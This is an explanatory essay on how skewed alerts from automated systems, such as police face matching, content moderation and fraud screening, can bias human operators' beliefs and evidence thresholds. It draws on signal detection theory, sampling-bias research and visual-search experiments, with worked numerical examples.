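# How skewed AI alerts train the humans who respond to them

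## Alerts, base rates, and the difference between obeying and learning

An alert, or flag, is a machine's signal that a case deserves human attention, and the operator is the person who receives it and decides what to do. Police officers, nurses, content moderators and reviewers of automated decisions all work as operators for part of the day. In England, for example, an operator may use the Police National Database to identify faces in stills that investigators send her from street cameras, phones and doorbells. Software compares each still with about 19 million police photographs of people in custody and returns those that resemble it closely enough. She checks them by eye. If she agrees that a face matches, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. Forces and agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025)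 of an independent test of the software.

Suppose that in one week she runs 100 searches for images of men and 100 for images of women, and gets 41 alerts for the men and 50 for the women. The gap is small and nothing on the screen explains it, but it recurs every week. A year later her force withdraws the software. Does she now judge faces as if she had never used it, or does she still find matches among women a little more readily? More generally, can people who respond to skewed alerts adopt the machine's pattern in their own judgments, and keep it after the machine is gone?

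Institutions often rely on the operator to catch the machine's errors. When the Home Office published evidence that its algorithm wrongly returned people from some demographic groups more often than others, it named the visual checks by trained users and investigating officers as the safeguard, and police reissued the training. Those checks protect less if the people making them have picked up the algorithm's bias.

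### The parts of an alert system

A case is whatever the system assesses, which in this example is one search. The software gives the case a score that measures how closely the best photograph resembles the image. If the score reaches the cut-off, the software returns the photograph, and the returned photograph is the alert. The operator's response is to confirm the match, reject it or look further. She may later get feedback, meaning any information about whether she was right.

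People choose the cut-off, and their choice greatly affects how many possible matches an operator sees. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cut-off after a review in September 2024 found the software biased. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer investigative leads, and the higher cut-off lasted only until the following month.

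Feedback is the part most likely to be missing. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. An operator can therefore see every face the software returned without finding out which matches were right.

Four rates describe how the software performs. The counts below are invented, and a search qualifies as flagged if it returns anyone.

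| One week of searches | Images of men | Images of women |
|---|---|---|
| All searches | 100 | 100 |
| Person is in the database | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged | 38 | 38 |
| Person is not in the database | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 3 | 12 |
| All alerts | 41 | 50 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem the system is meant to find, is 40% for both sexes. Sensitivity, the share of those problems that the system flags, is 95% (38 of 40) for both. The false-alarm rate, the share of problem-free cases that the system flags, is 5% for the men and 20% for the women. Precision, the share of flagged cases that have the problem, is 93% for the men (38 of 41) and 76% for the women (38 of 50).

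Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the software. If only 4 in 100 of the women were in the database and the software were as good as before, only about one in six alerts on women would be correct. The same software can therefore give operators a very different proportion of correct alerts in one place than in another.

### When an uneven stream of alerts is skewed

Alerts are skewed when their distribution across groups, places or types of case does not match that of the problem they are meant to find. Uneven alerts are not necessarily skewed. A hospital's infection alarm should sound more often in intensive care than in an outpatient clinic, and if women really were twice as likely as men to be in the police database, a good system would produce many more alerts for women. Telling skew from a real difference requires knowing the base rates from a source other than the alerts.

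Even then, the alert counts will seldom match the problem exactly. If a system has 95% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate for everybody, and 80 of the 100 women and 40 of the 100 men are in the database, it produces 80 alerts for the women and 50 for the men. That is a ratio of 1.6 to 1, while the true ratio is 2 to 1. False alarms pull the counts towards equality, so a system that treats every group alike can still understate a real difference, though the larger distortions have other causes.

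One source of skew is that the system operates in some places and not in others. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, once had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, archived by News Sniffer, recounts that an independent analysis in 2022 found Meta's systems flagged Arabic content at a significantly higher rate than Hebrew content, even after allowing for the number of speakers. The analysis attributed the disparity partly to the lack of Hebrew software. The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta, in its reply to the analysis, said a new Hebrew classifier would improve its handling of sudden surges in violating posts.

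A system can also cover everybody but make more errors on some groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the police face-matching software for the Home Office. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that, at a lower cut-off, the false-alarm rates were 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce 4 false alarms if the people are white and 550 if they are Black. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

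The remaining source is a cut-off that differs between groups. A December 2023 letter to Meta from Senator Warren's office, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives an example. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful when its software was 80% certain of a violation. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, it lowered the cut-off to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. The software hid these comments without a human operator, but the same change to a system that feeds human reviewers would fill their queue with posts from one place. Companies have reasons to lower a cut-off. In the same weeks, Meta also lowered its cut-off for violent images from Israel and Gaza, according to an Oversight Board case in the CYRILLA collection of digital-rights law. As a result, it missed fewer violating posts and removed more content overall.

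Using one cut-off for everybody does not guarantee even treatment. The police software applied the same cut-off to every search, and raising it greatly reduced the bias because the errors had been concentrated in some groups' scores.

These sources look alike to the operator, who sees more alerts about one group, but good feedback would reveal some more easily than others. If the software makes more false alarms on women, or has a lower cut-off for them, then other things being equal a larger share of the alerts on women will be wrong, and an operator who learns the outcome of each alert can notice this. Uneven coverage is harder to detect. If a system scans only Arabic posts, every alert a moderator checks may be correct, and she can still end up with a false idea of which language the problem posts are in.

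### Telling cases apart, and how much evidence is enough

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, splits a judgment into two parts, and this split helps describe what such an operator might have learned. The first part is the amount of evidence each case gives her. Cases with the problem tend to give more evidence than cases without it, but the two kinds overlap, so she can mistake one for the other. The second part is her decision threshold, the amount of evidence she requires before judging that the problem is present.

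Her results depend on how well she can tell the two kinds of case apart and on where she has set the threshold. A sentry in wartime may challenge fainter noises than he would in peacetime. Because his hearing is no better, he will also challenge more stray dogs.

Psychologists calculate both quantities from two shares: H, the share of true problems to which a person says yes, and F, the share of problem-free cases to which she also says yes. Write z for the conversion of a share into a distance along the standard bell curve. The ability to tell cases apart is then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the position of the threshold is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where a lower c means that she requires less evidence. (Psychologists usually call d′ "sensitivity", an unlucky overlap with the machine's sensitivity defined above.)

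Suppose the operator compares pairs of photographs by eye and confirms 84% of the true matches and 16% of the false ones. Her sensitivity (d′) is about 2 and her criterion (c) is 0. If she relaxes her threshold, she might confirm 93% and 31%, which leaves d′ at about 2 but lowers c to −0.5. If instead her eye gets worse, she might confirm 69% and 31%, which lowers d′ to about 1 and leaves c at 0. She confirms 31% of the false matches in both cases, but for different reasons. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the corresponding point about detections in *Beyond detection rate*. When a person finds fewer targets, the detection rate alone doesn't show why. If her false alarms have risen, she has become worse at telling cases apart; if they have also fallen, she has become stricter.

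*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule for the best threshold, which depends on the odds that the problem is absent and the relative harm of the two errors. A person should ask for less evidence where the problem is common or where missing it would do more harm. So someone who has come to believe that a problem is common in one group has, given that belief, a reason to accept weaker evidence there. If the belief came from skewed alerts, the reason is a bad one, but she can act on it without being careless.

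The theory also fits people whose task is to find the machine's errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of a system's inaccurate and unfair outputs. To detect unfairness, the checker first needs a standard of what counts as fair, because without one nobody can say which of her judgments were hits.

### Following an alert, learning a pattern, losing skill

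An operator who works with skewed alerts may make skewed decisions simply because she follows the alerts. Often this is sensible, because she has looked at the evidence and agrees. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is less sensible. In both cases the skew comes from the alert in front of her, so if she is only following alerts, it should disappear from her decisions when the alerts are removed.

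An operator who has learned a pattern from alerts expects to find the problem where the alerts used to fall, even in cases that no machine has flagged. After the alerts stop, her decisions should still lean the way the alerts did, mostly because she requires different amounts of evidence for different groups. This can be useful. A nurse who has worked with a well-made alarm may have learned to spot the patients it would have flagged. An operator can also learn to lean against the alerts. If she discovers that alerts on women are often wrong, she may start to demand more evidence before she confirms any match on a woman.

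Deskilling is the loss of ability through disuse, and it can happen even when the alerts are unbiased. Someone who has let the software find the faces for a year may have become worse at comparing them. Once the alerts stop, she should miss more true matches and accept more false ones, with no particular bias towards the groups the software used to flag.

The earlier numbers show how these would look in a test without software. Suppose a colleague who never used it confirms 84% of true matches and 16% of false ones, for men and women alike. If our operator was only following alerts, she will score the same as the colleague. If she has learned the machine's pattern, she might still score 84% and 16% on men but 93% and 31% on women. If she has lost skill, she might score 69% and 31% on both. Real people may show a mixture, and skill can also fade unevenly if the software took over only one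 kind of case. A test therefore has to record true and false matches separately for each group. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, warn about tests made up only of cases that have the problem, because anyone who has started to say yes more often will look more accurate on them.

### Carry-over

Carry-over is the difference that past exposure to a system makes to decisions taken without it. Measuring it requires comparing people who had the system and lost it with people who never had it, at the same time and on the same kind of cases. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) formally define this contrast as the "skilling effect". They read a negative value as a sign of deskilling and a positive one as a sign of upskilling. Those labels are too broad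 for skewed alerts, because an operator who has kept all her skill but learned a bad threshold will also make worse decisions than a colleague who never had the system.

The operator needs to be compared with the colleague because comparing her last week with the software to her first week without it would also measure the loss of the software's help. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that poorer work after a useful tool is removed is not, by itself, evidence that using the tool harmed the person. For example, a bookkeeper who is good at arithmetic still works more slowly on the day her calculator breaks.

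Comparing her unaided work before the software arrived with her unaided work after it left is better, but it still fails because people also change for reasons unrelated to the software. They practise, tire, forget and hear how their cases turned out. Wang and Baiocchi add that the mix of cases can change and shrinking resources can force different decisions.

Suppose the operator found 84% of true matches before the software was introduced and 84% after it was removed. If colleagues in a similar force without the software improved from 84% to 90% over the same year through practice alone, she has missed out on six points of improvement. If she instead fell from 84% to 78%, and the colleagues fell just as far because the camera images had got worse, the carry-over is zero even though her before-and-after figures show a loss.

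The colleagues have to be comparable for this to work. A force that buys face-matching software may differ from one that does not in its crime, staff or budget, and the surest remedy is to assign the system at random. Yet only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed took any account of how people change with repeated use. Researchers also have to keep measuring the comparison group for as long as the question is open. If former users and non-users differ in the first month but not in the sixth, the former users may have lost the pattern or the non-users may have moved towards them, and researchers need measurements of both groups to tell which.

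## How counts of alerts turn into beliefs about where the problem is

Operators seldom have figures on how common a problem is in each group they deal with. They know the cases they have seen, and most of those came from alerts. An operator can form a belief from these cases by reviewing the flagged ones, confirming some, remembering those she confirmed, and later judging how common the problem is in a group by how many she can remember. But that number also depends on how well the system finds the problem in that group, and she cannot tell from memory how much each factor contributed.

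### Equal fraud, unequal alerts

Suppose a benefits office uses software to screen 1,000 claims from group A and 1,000 from group B for fraud. Fraud is equally common in both groups, but the software finds more of it in A and raises more false alarms there.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims (base rate 5%) | 50 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
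| Fraudulent claims flagged | 40 | 20 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Honest claims flagged | 95 | 47.5 |
| All flags | 135 | 67.5 |
| Precision | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 10 | 30 |

(The half claims are averages over many such batches.)

If she investigates every flag and judges each claim correctly, she confirms 40 frauds in A and 20 in B. She then wrongly concludes from these accurate results that A is twice as bad.

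Her manager might check whether the software's flags are less reliable for one group. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 29.6% in both groups, because the software raises half as many true alarms in B and half as many false ones. But precision doesn't account for the frauds the software missed, and it missed three times as many in B.

The manager could learn a little more by looking at precision and the number of flags together. If the software worked equally well on both groups and B had half as much fraud, only 17% of the flags on B would be correct, because precision falls when fraud is rarer. Twice as many flags on A at the same precision therefore suggests that the software's error rates differ between the groups. The manager still couldn't tell whether fraud differs too, because the same counts would appear if B had half as much fraud, the software found 80% of it in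 both groups, and only the false-alarm rates differed (10% for A and about 4.9% for B).

### What it takes to correct the count

Bayes' rule gives the correction. The share of claims that are both fraudulent and flagged equals the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity, so dividing by the sensitivity recovers the base rate:

base rate = (confirmed cases ÷ all cases) ÷ sensitivity

For A this is 4% ÷ 0.8, and for B it is 2% ÷ 0.4, so both come to 5%. In counts, 40 ÷ 0.8 and 20 ÷ 0.4 both give 50 frauds.

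To do this she needs to know how many claims the software screened in each group and its sensitivity for each group, and she has to trust her own confirmations. If she used the software's overall sensitivity instead, which is 60% here, she would estimate 67 frauds in A and 33 in B, and A would still look twice as bad.

She cannot work out the sensitivity from flagged claims, because it also depends on the frauds the software missed. To estimate those, somebody has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. A hundred from A would contain about one fraud and a hundred from B about three. These numbers are too small to tell the groups apart, so the office would have to check several hundred claims from each. If a system does not scan a group at all, as when Meta had no software for hostile speech in Hebrew, its sensitivity for that group is zero, and the calculation is impossible because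 there are no alerts.

People might also correct only part of the way. Hübert and Little (2023), in *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing*, offer a formula for this. They wrote it mainly with police chiefs in mind, who detect more crime where they send more officers, but it also fits alerts if sensitivity takes the place of police time. Let p be the true rate, s the sensitivity, and ν a number from 0 (full correction) to 1 (none). The rate the person believes in is then

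sp ÷ [(1 − ν)s + ν]

An operator with ν = 1 believes that 4% of A's claims and 2% of B's are fraudulent. At ν = 0.5, halfway to the right method, she believes the rates are about 4.4% and 2.9%, so she still thinks fraud is over 50% more common in A. Hübert and Little call this mistake "selection neglect", a term they take from earlier economists.

### Whether people make the correction

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) that people judge the world from samples that are often biased, and that they lack the ability to understand and control for the bias. On this view, a person can remember and reason well and still be wrong because the cases she saw were biased.

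In *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments*, Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues (1999) tested this by letting people gather their own information about a rare event. Someone who wants to know what share of drug users have HIV can pick drug users and see how many have it, or pick some people with HIV and some without and see how many in each group use drugs. The second method brings in far more HIV cases than she would meet by chance, and participants who searched this way gave estimates that were too high. Those who used the first method gave quite accurate estimates. An alert queue resembles the second method because the software picks cases that look like the rare event.

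The estimates were less biased than the samples, so the participants may have corrected a little or held on to their earlier beliefs. They did not correct enough, and the experimenters concluded that people fail to understand how their own way of sampling limits what they can infer.

Warning people that advice is based on a biased sample may not stop it from influencing them. *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice* (Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments that tried several kinds of warning. Participants estimated health risks, such as the risk of HIV given drug addiction, after reading advice from one or two experts and a short description of the sample it was based on. Some samples were valid and others seriously biased, but both kinds of advice strongly affected the estimates. This remained true when participants saw valid and invalid advice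 side by side, when they believed the advice was invalid, and after the experimenters had fully explained what was wrong with it. Being good with numbers did not protect participants either.

Such samples can be heavily distorted. Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi, in *Metacognition*, mention samples in which half the people had HIV, against a true rate of 0.1%. They also describe an experiment in which participants watched television programmes reporting the day's winning stocks. Some wins appeared in more than one programme. Participants understood that two programmes on the same day carry the same news, and the experimenters reminded them not to count it twice, but they still judged stocks with repeated reports to be more successful. A system that flags the same claimant three times for one irregularity could mislead an operator in the same way.

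Why people fail to correct is less clear. Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi tentatively suggest that people have learned from experience that they usually lack the information to correct a sample, and so give up even when the correction is easy. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* casts doubt on the explanation that people simply fail to notice the influence on them. Its participants were swayed by sources they knew to be right only half the time. When asked, they could report this influence and that it grew with the number of such sources on the same side. But the influence did not significantly reduce their accuracy, so they may have had little reason to resist it.

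Fiedler and Plessner (2004) gave 40 coaches of team sports a biased sample of a football player's performance. The coaches could be led to overrate him, but making them aware of how the sample came about helped. Coaches are closer to operators than most laboratory participants are, because judging performance from scattered observations is part of their job. Still, this was one experiment with only 40 people, and an operator would also need somebody to tell her how the software had selected her cases.

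### Outcomes that never arrive

Even an operator who wanted to correct her count would get the wrong figure for sensitivity from her own experience. In *Psychological Review* in 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people remain confident in judgments that are often poor. Part of their answer was that people tend to see what happened in the cases they accepted but not in those they rejected, and seldom look for evidence that would prove them wrong.

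Suppose 70% of the applicants for a job would do it well, and an employer chooses among them at random. He sees about 70% of his recruits succeed and may credit his own judgment. He never learns that about 70% of the people he turned away would have succeeded too.

In the benefits office, the software determines which claims get checked. The operator learns the truth about 67.5 of B's claims, and the office pays the other 932.5 without a check, including 30 frauds. Because the software flagged every fraud she knows about, its sensitivity looks to her like 100% in both groups, and dividing her count of frauds by 100% doesn't change it.

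She may also fill in the missing outcomes herself. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes experiments by Cox in which people made guesses about strangers and some got no feedback. Those people were much more likely to misremember being told that their stereotyped guesses were right. If operators do the same, they could later remember an unresolved alert on a claimant from A as a fraud. Nobody seems to have tested this with alerts, and reviewing a claim is very different from guessing about a stranger in an experiment.

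### How a false belief avoids correction

So far the operator has reviewed only what the software sent her. Many operators also choose some cases themselves, and their beliefs about where the problem is will influence which cases they choose. Those choices can keep them from seeing evidence that would correct their beliefs.

The organisational theorist Jerker Denrell has studied a simple version of this, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and would never again sit on a cold one. His page on the *Hot Stove Effect* gives trust as an example. People who wrongly believe that others cannot be trusted avoid them and so never find out that they were wrong, while people who trust too readily deal with others and soon learn better. Similarly, an operator who believes that group B is mostly honest would open few of B's unflagged claims and have little chance of finding the 30 frauds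 among them.

Colleagues can normally correct one another's beliefs because their experiences differ. In *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions*, Denrell and Le Mens model a group whose members prefer to try whatever is popular. If most of them happen by chance to dislike an option, all of them are unlikely to try it again, so their opinion of it doesn't change. In an office where everybody uses the same software, a shared belief doesn't depend on chance, because the same skewed alerts push everybody's beliefs the same way.

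This explains why a false belief about B might last. The false belief about A can last too, even though the operator looks at A all the time, if she judges A by the number of frauds she finds. The more she looks, the more she finds, and the worse A seems. The belief would fade if she opened A's claims at random and counted frauds per claim opened, since she would find 5%.

Hübert and Little work out where this ends. Their main example is a police chief who divides his officers' time between two groups. With no prejudice and correct beliefs, he gives each group time in proportion to its crime rate. If group A actually has 1.2 times as much crime as group B, he should spend about 55% of the time on A. If he corrects only halfway (ν = 0.5), he settles at about 64% under their formula and believes that A has 1.75 times as much crime. His records then match his beliefs, and the split is right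 given those beliefs, so he sees no reason to change anything.

The mistake needs a difference to work on. In the model, if crime rates are equal and the chief has no prejudice, there is a steady state in which he divides the time equally and believes the truth, even though he reasons badly. Skewed alerts could supply the missing difference, and one person's error can also spread. In an extension where officers learn from each other's data, one officer's excessive policing of a group leads others to overestimate its crime rate. (Something similar can happen when records of past detections feed back into the software itself, or when moderators' decisions become its training labels.)

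Hübert and Little's results are mathematical and assume a particular form of bad reasoning. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, asked whether false beliefs about groups could arise without any bad reasoning. They simulated an agent that repeatedly asks one of four groups for help, choosing by Thompson sampling, a standard method with mathematical guarantees of good performance. Every group helps 90% of the time, but the agent starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If the first group it tries helps, the estimate for that group rises to 67%, and after a second success to 75%. The other three stay at 50%, so the agent goes back to the first group more and more often. It gets help nearly every time, so it has little reason to find out that the others are just as good.

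People behaved similarly. In the first experiment, 399 online participants played a game set in an invented city, where they chose business partners from four made-up groups over 40 rounds and earned a cent whenever a partner helped. In the version with equal groups and no initial stereotypes, those who chose freely met their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite 5 times. They guessed that the favourite would help 86 times out of 100 and the least favourite 42, although the true figure was 90 for both.

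The second experiment matters more for operators. Some of its 2,005 participants made no choices and instead watched a sequence of partners that another participant had chosen. The table gives the average guesses, out of 100, for each person's groups, from highest-ranked to lowest-ranked.

| What participants saw | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners they chose themselves | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
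| Another person's choices and rewards | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| Another person's choices, rewards in shuffled order | 91 | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| All four groups equally often | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

Some spread in the guesses is inevitable, because ranking each person's groups from best to worst makes chance differences look real. Even participants who met each group the same number of times gave guesses from 90 down to 68. Lopsided samples widened the spread, at least as much for people who had not chosen them as for those who had. The standard deviation of a participant's four guesses averaged 8.8 for those who met all groups equally, 12.9 for those who chose their own samples, and 14.3 for those who watched the same choices and rewards. An operator whose queue comes from a machine is in much the same position as the people who watched, so she can end up with a distorted view of group B without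 having preferred group A or chosen to look at it.

The comparison has limits. In the game, success was common and participants saw the result of every encounter. An operator whose flags are right less than a third of the time is disappointed much more often and might look elsewhere sooner. Participants in the first experiment also did better when the groups' success rates really differed, at 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. They found the best group and estimated most of the rates more accurately, but were still wrong about the groups they met least.

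### The case for learning from the machine

Much of this may be reasonable on the operators' part. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths's simulated agent made good use of what it knew, and they cite earlier work by Le Mens and Denrell (2011) in which an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly can still form biased impressions if information about one group is always available and information about the other is not. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, a 2025 follow-up, exploring has a cost, and even the best possible decision-maker can form wrong impressions. Investigating an unflagged claim likewise takes time from claims that are more likely to be fraudulent.

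Learning from alerts can also be reasonable because the machine is usually right. For the operator with 40 confirmed frauds in A and 20 in B, perhaps A has twice as much fraud and the software finds the same share of it in both groups, or perhaps fraud is equally common and the software finds half as much of it in B. As the earlier figures showed, both explanations can fit everything she sees, including the precision. Her cases therefore give her no reason to change how likely she thinks each one is, and she has to rely on what she believed before. If nine in ten of the systems she has known found the problem equally well in every group, and she has no other information, she should be 90% confident that A has more fraud. She would be wrong here, but this reasoning would serve her well over a career. An operator who refused to learn anything from alerts would lose a lot of true information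 about where problems are.

The argument depends on her having no better information. Once she learns that this software finds 80% of the fraud in A and 40% in B, the record of other systems is no longer relevant, and a rational learner would drop the belief at once. Fiedler's participants kept using advice even after a full explanation of its faults, which suggests that real people would drop only part of the belief. But they were making one-off estimates with little at stake, and an operator who sees her own figures corrected might respond better.

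Agreement among colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 50 reviewers all learned from the same software that A is worse, their experience may add up to little more than one observation about the software, even though a newcomer could reasonably take their agreement as strong confirmation. Checking a sample of several hundred unflagged claims is too much work for any one reviewer, but the office that employs them may easily be able to do it. It can therefore be unreasonable for the office to leave the belief untested, even if each reviewer has good reason to hold it.

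Hübert and Little propose testing whether false beliefs are behind a disparity by giving officers accurate and trustworthy crime rates from outside their own records. They argue that discrimination should fall if selection neglect is at work, and that if it does not fall, sincere but mistaken beliefs were not the cause. Fiedler's experiments make that second inference less secure, because people can go on relying on a sample after they have understood that it was biased. An operator who still treats group A more harshly after seeing the correct figures may be prejudiced, or she may be unable to discard the beliefs she formed over a year of alerts.

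## How uneven alerts shift attention and the evidence people require

An operator who fully accepted the corrected fraud figures could still treat group A differently. Months of skewed alerts may have trained her to look first where problems used to turn up, or to accept weaker evidence for one group than for the other. Neither habit requires her to believe anything about the groups. Psychologists have studied both habits for more than twenty years, though mostly with simple images on a screen and without machine alerts.

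### Looking where targets have been

People find things faster in places where they have often found them before, an effect called location probability learning. Geng and Behrmann (2002), in *Probability cuing of target location facilitates visual search implicitly in normal participants*, asked 16 students and 9 older adults to find an L or an F among other letters and press a button to show which it was. Each trial showed six letters, one per column. The target was equally likely to be in any column for 72 trials, then was on one side of the screen 80% of the time for the next 225. Nobody told the participants about this change.

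In the even trials, response times for the two outermost columns differed by 124 milliseconds, which could have been due to chance. In the uneven trials, participants responded 328 milliseconds faster in the outermost column on the favoured side than in the one opposite. All the older adults and 12 of the students said afterwards that they had not noticed any pattern.

This could be a short-lived effect of repetition. A target is easier to find if it appears where the last one did, and such repeats are more common on the favoured side. Later experiments therefore added a stage in which the target appeared equally often everywhere. In several reports, including *Rapid acquisition but slow extinction of an attentional bias in space* (Jiang, Swallow and colleagues, 2013), the bias did not shrink at all during this stage, and some psychologists concluded that it was a fixed and largely unconscious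 habit.

Giménez-Fernández, Luque and colleagues (2021), in *Is probabilistic cuing of visual search an inflexible attentional habit?*, pooled 42 such studies, including the 2013 work, and found that the bias shrank once the trials became even. The studies averaged 377 uneven trials followed by 202 even ones. The standardised effect (the average difference in performance divided by how much that difference varied between people) fell from 1.19 to 0.69, and the time advantage fell from roughly 136 milliseconds to 79. They suspect that the experiments showing no decline were too small to detect one. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and after one of their four corrections for this, the effect in the even stage was no longer distinguishable from zero.

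Some persistence would be reasonable anyway. If one quadrant of the screen holds 50% of the targets for 377 trials and 25% for the next 202, it has held 41% of all the targets by the end. Someone who does not know the rule has changed has good reason to look there first.

Golan, Ramgir and Lamy (2025), in *Statistical learning of target location guides attention proactively*, tested this explanation by telling people that the rule had changed. In their first experiment, 32 students did 360 trials in which one of five locations held 60% of the search targets, then 360 in which all five were equally likely. The advantage of the favoured location fell from 306 milliseconds to 118, a standardised effect of 0.6. In the second, an experimenter told 42 new students after the learning stage that one location had held more targets and that this would now stop. When they were free to look anywhere,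 they were still 127 milliseconds faster at the old location, and they were 62 milliseconds faster there even when an arrow had just directed them elsewhere. Knowing about the change clearly did not remove the bias, although Golan and colleagues' description of it as "largely inflexible" is a little strong given how far it fell in their first experiment.

### From a search display to a beat or a caseload

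A search display most resembles work in which the same things always appear in the same positions. A security guard watching a wall of camera feeds might still look first at the screen that software used to highlight, and a claims reviewer might still start with the box on the form where he used to find discrepancies.

A police beat is a poorer match. *Exploring the carry-over of top-down attentional settings in dynamic conditions* describes experiments by Jiang and Swallow in which people searched a display lying flat on a table, then walked a quarter of the way round it. The bias moved with them because they had learned to favour a direction relative to their own bodies. Such a direction no longer corresponds to a particular street once an officer has turned a corner, so an officer who keeps returning to the street where alerts used to come from is probably acting on a plan or a belief.

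The bias also doesn't always carry over to another task. Golan and colleagues found that it did when they mixed in trials where people only had to report letters shown for a tenth of a second. But Sha, Remington and Jiang (2018), in *Statistical learning of anomalous regions in complex faux X-ray images*, found no transfer between detecting an anomaly and discriminating one, even though the images were similar and the learning persisted within each task.

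The delays are also tiny. A tenth of a second hardly matters to a reviewer who reads every claim to the end, but it could matter to a guard who has only a moment for each screen, because where people look first affects what they notice at all when time is short. In Golan and colleagues' letter task, 38% of the letters people reported correctly during learning came from the favoured location, compared with an average of 15% from each of the others, and in the even stage the figures were still 30% and 18%.

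People can learn to ignore places too. *Distractor filtering is affected by local and global distractor probability* reports that people quickly learned to pay less attention to a location where something eye-catching but irrelevant kept appearing, and that some of this effect remained after the distractions stopped. An operator might similarly learn to overlook a part of the screen where most alerts had been false.

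How often each kind of target appears matters more than location learning in explaining why an operator would treat group A's claims differently from group B's. Location learning cannot explain this by itself, because a claimant's group has no position on the screen.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

Psychologists use "prevalence" to mean the base rate among the cases a person sees. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching for rare targets miss a much larger share of them than people searching for common ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of trials or fewer.

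People change how much evidence they require depending on how common targets are. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested whether people miss rare targets because they get bored and press "no" too quickly. They made targets extremely common to see whether the frequent "yes" answers would speed up. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes their summary: when 98% of simulated bags contained a target, false alarms rose, but "yes" answers did not get faster. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that searches that find nothing tend to be shorter when targets are rare, so people may also give up sooner.

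The effect also occurs in skilled work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports an experiment in the breast screening service of an urban hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together, so half the cases they saw had cancer. The readers in the clinic missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers than these six did. The six may have been more careful because they knew they were in a study, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

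Airport screeners show the same weakness. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes a test in which newly trained screeners searched five sets of bags, with banned objects common only in the fourth. They detected more in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when banned objects were rare again. This result has encouraged interest in retraining people with frequent targets, but practice on the first four sets may also explain some of the improvement in the fifth.

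People seem to keep something close to a separate threshold for each kind of target, which matters to an operator with two groups in one queue. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants looked for two features at once and missed the rarer one more often. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when people searched for several targets, their performance on each improved step by step with its prevalence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a much larger but less controlled example, an airport-scanner game. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

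*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and offers an alternative explanation, attributing most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. That may be right when there is only one kind of target. But mind wandering should make people miss common and rare targets alike when both appear in the same stream, so it does not easily explain why people miss the rarer kind more often.

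### Thresholds that outlast the cases that set them

A shifted threshold is a concern after the alerts stop only if it persists. Wolfe (2022) examined whether such shifts persist in *How one block of trials influences the next*. The 803 participants used an app to judge whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, of which either 50% or 20% showed melanomas. Participants either learned after each answer whether they were right or got no feedback.

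After a block with feedback in which half the pictures were melanomas, people generally required less evidence in the next block to call a picture a melanoma. After a block with feedback in which 20% were melanomas, they required more. The shifts were modest, with standardised effects between 0.2 and 0.5, but they were as large in the second half of the next block as in the first. They also did not fade measurably with the time between blocks, which ranged from minutes to days. People's ability to tell melanomas from moles barely changed. Wolfe compares the effect to education, since people had apparently learned how to answer and kept answering that way.

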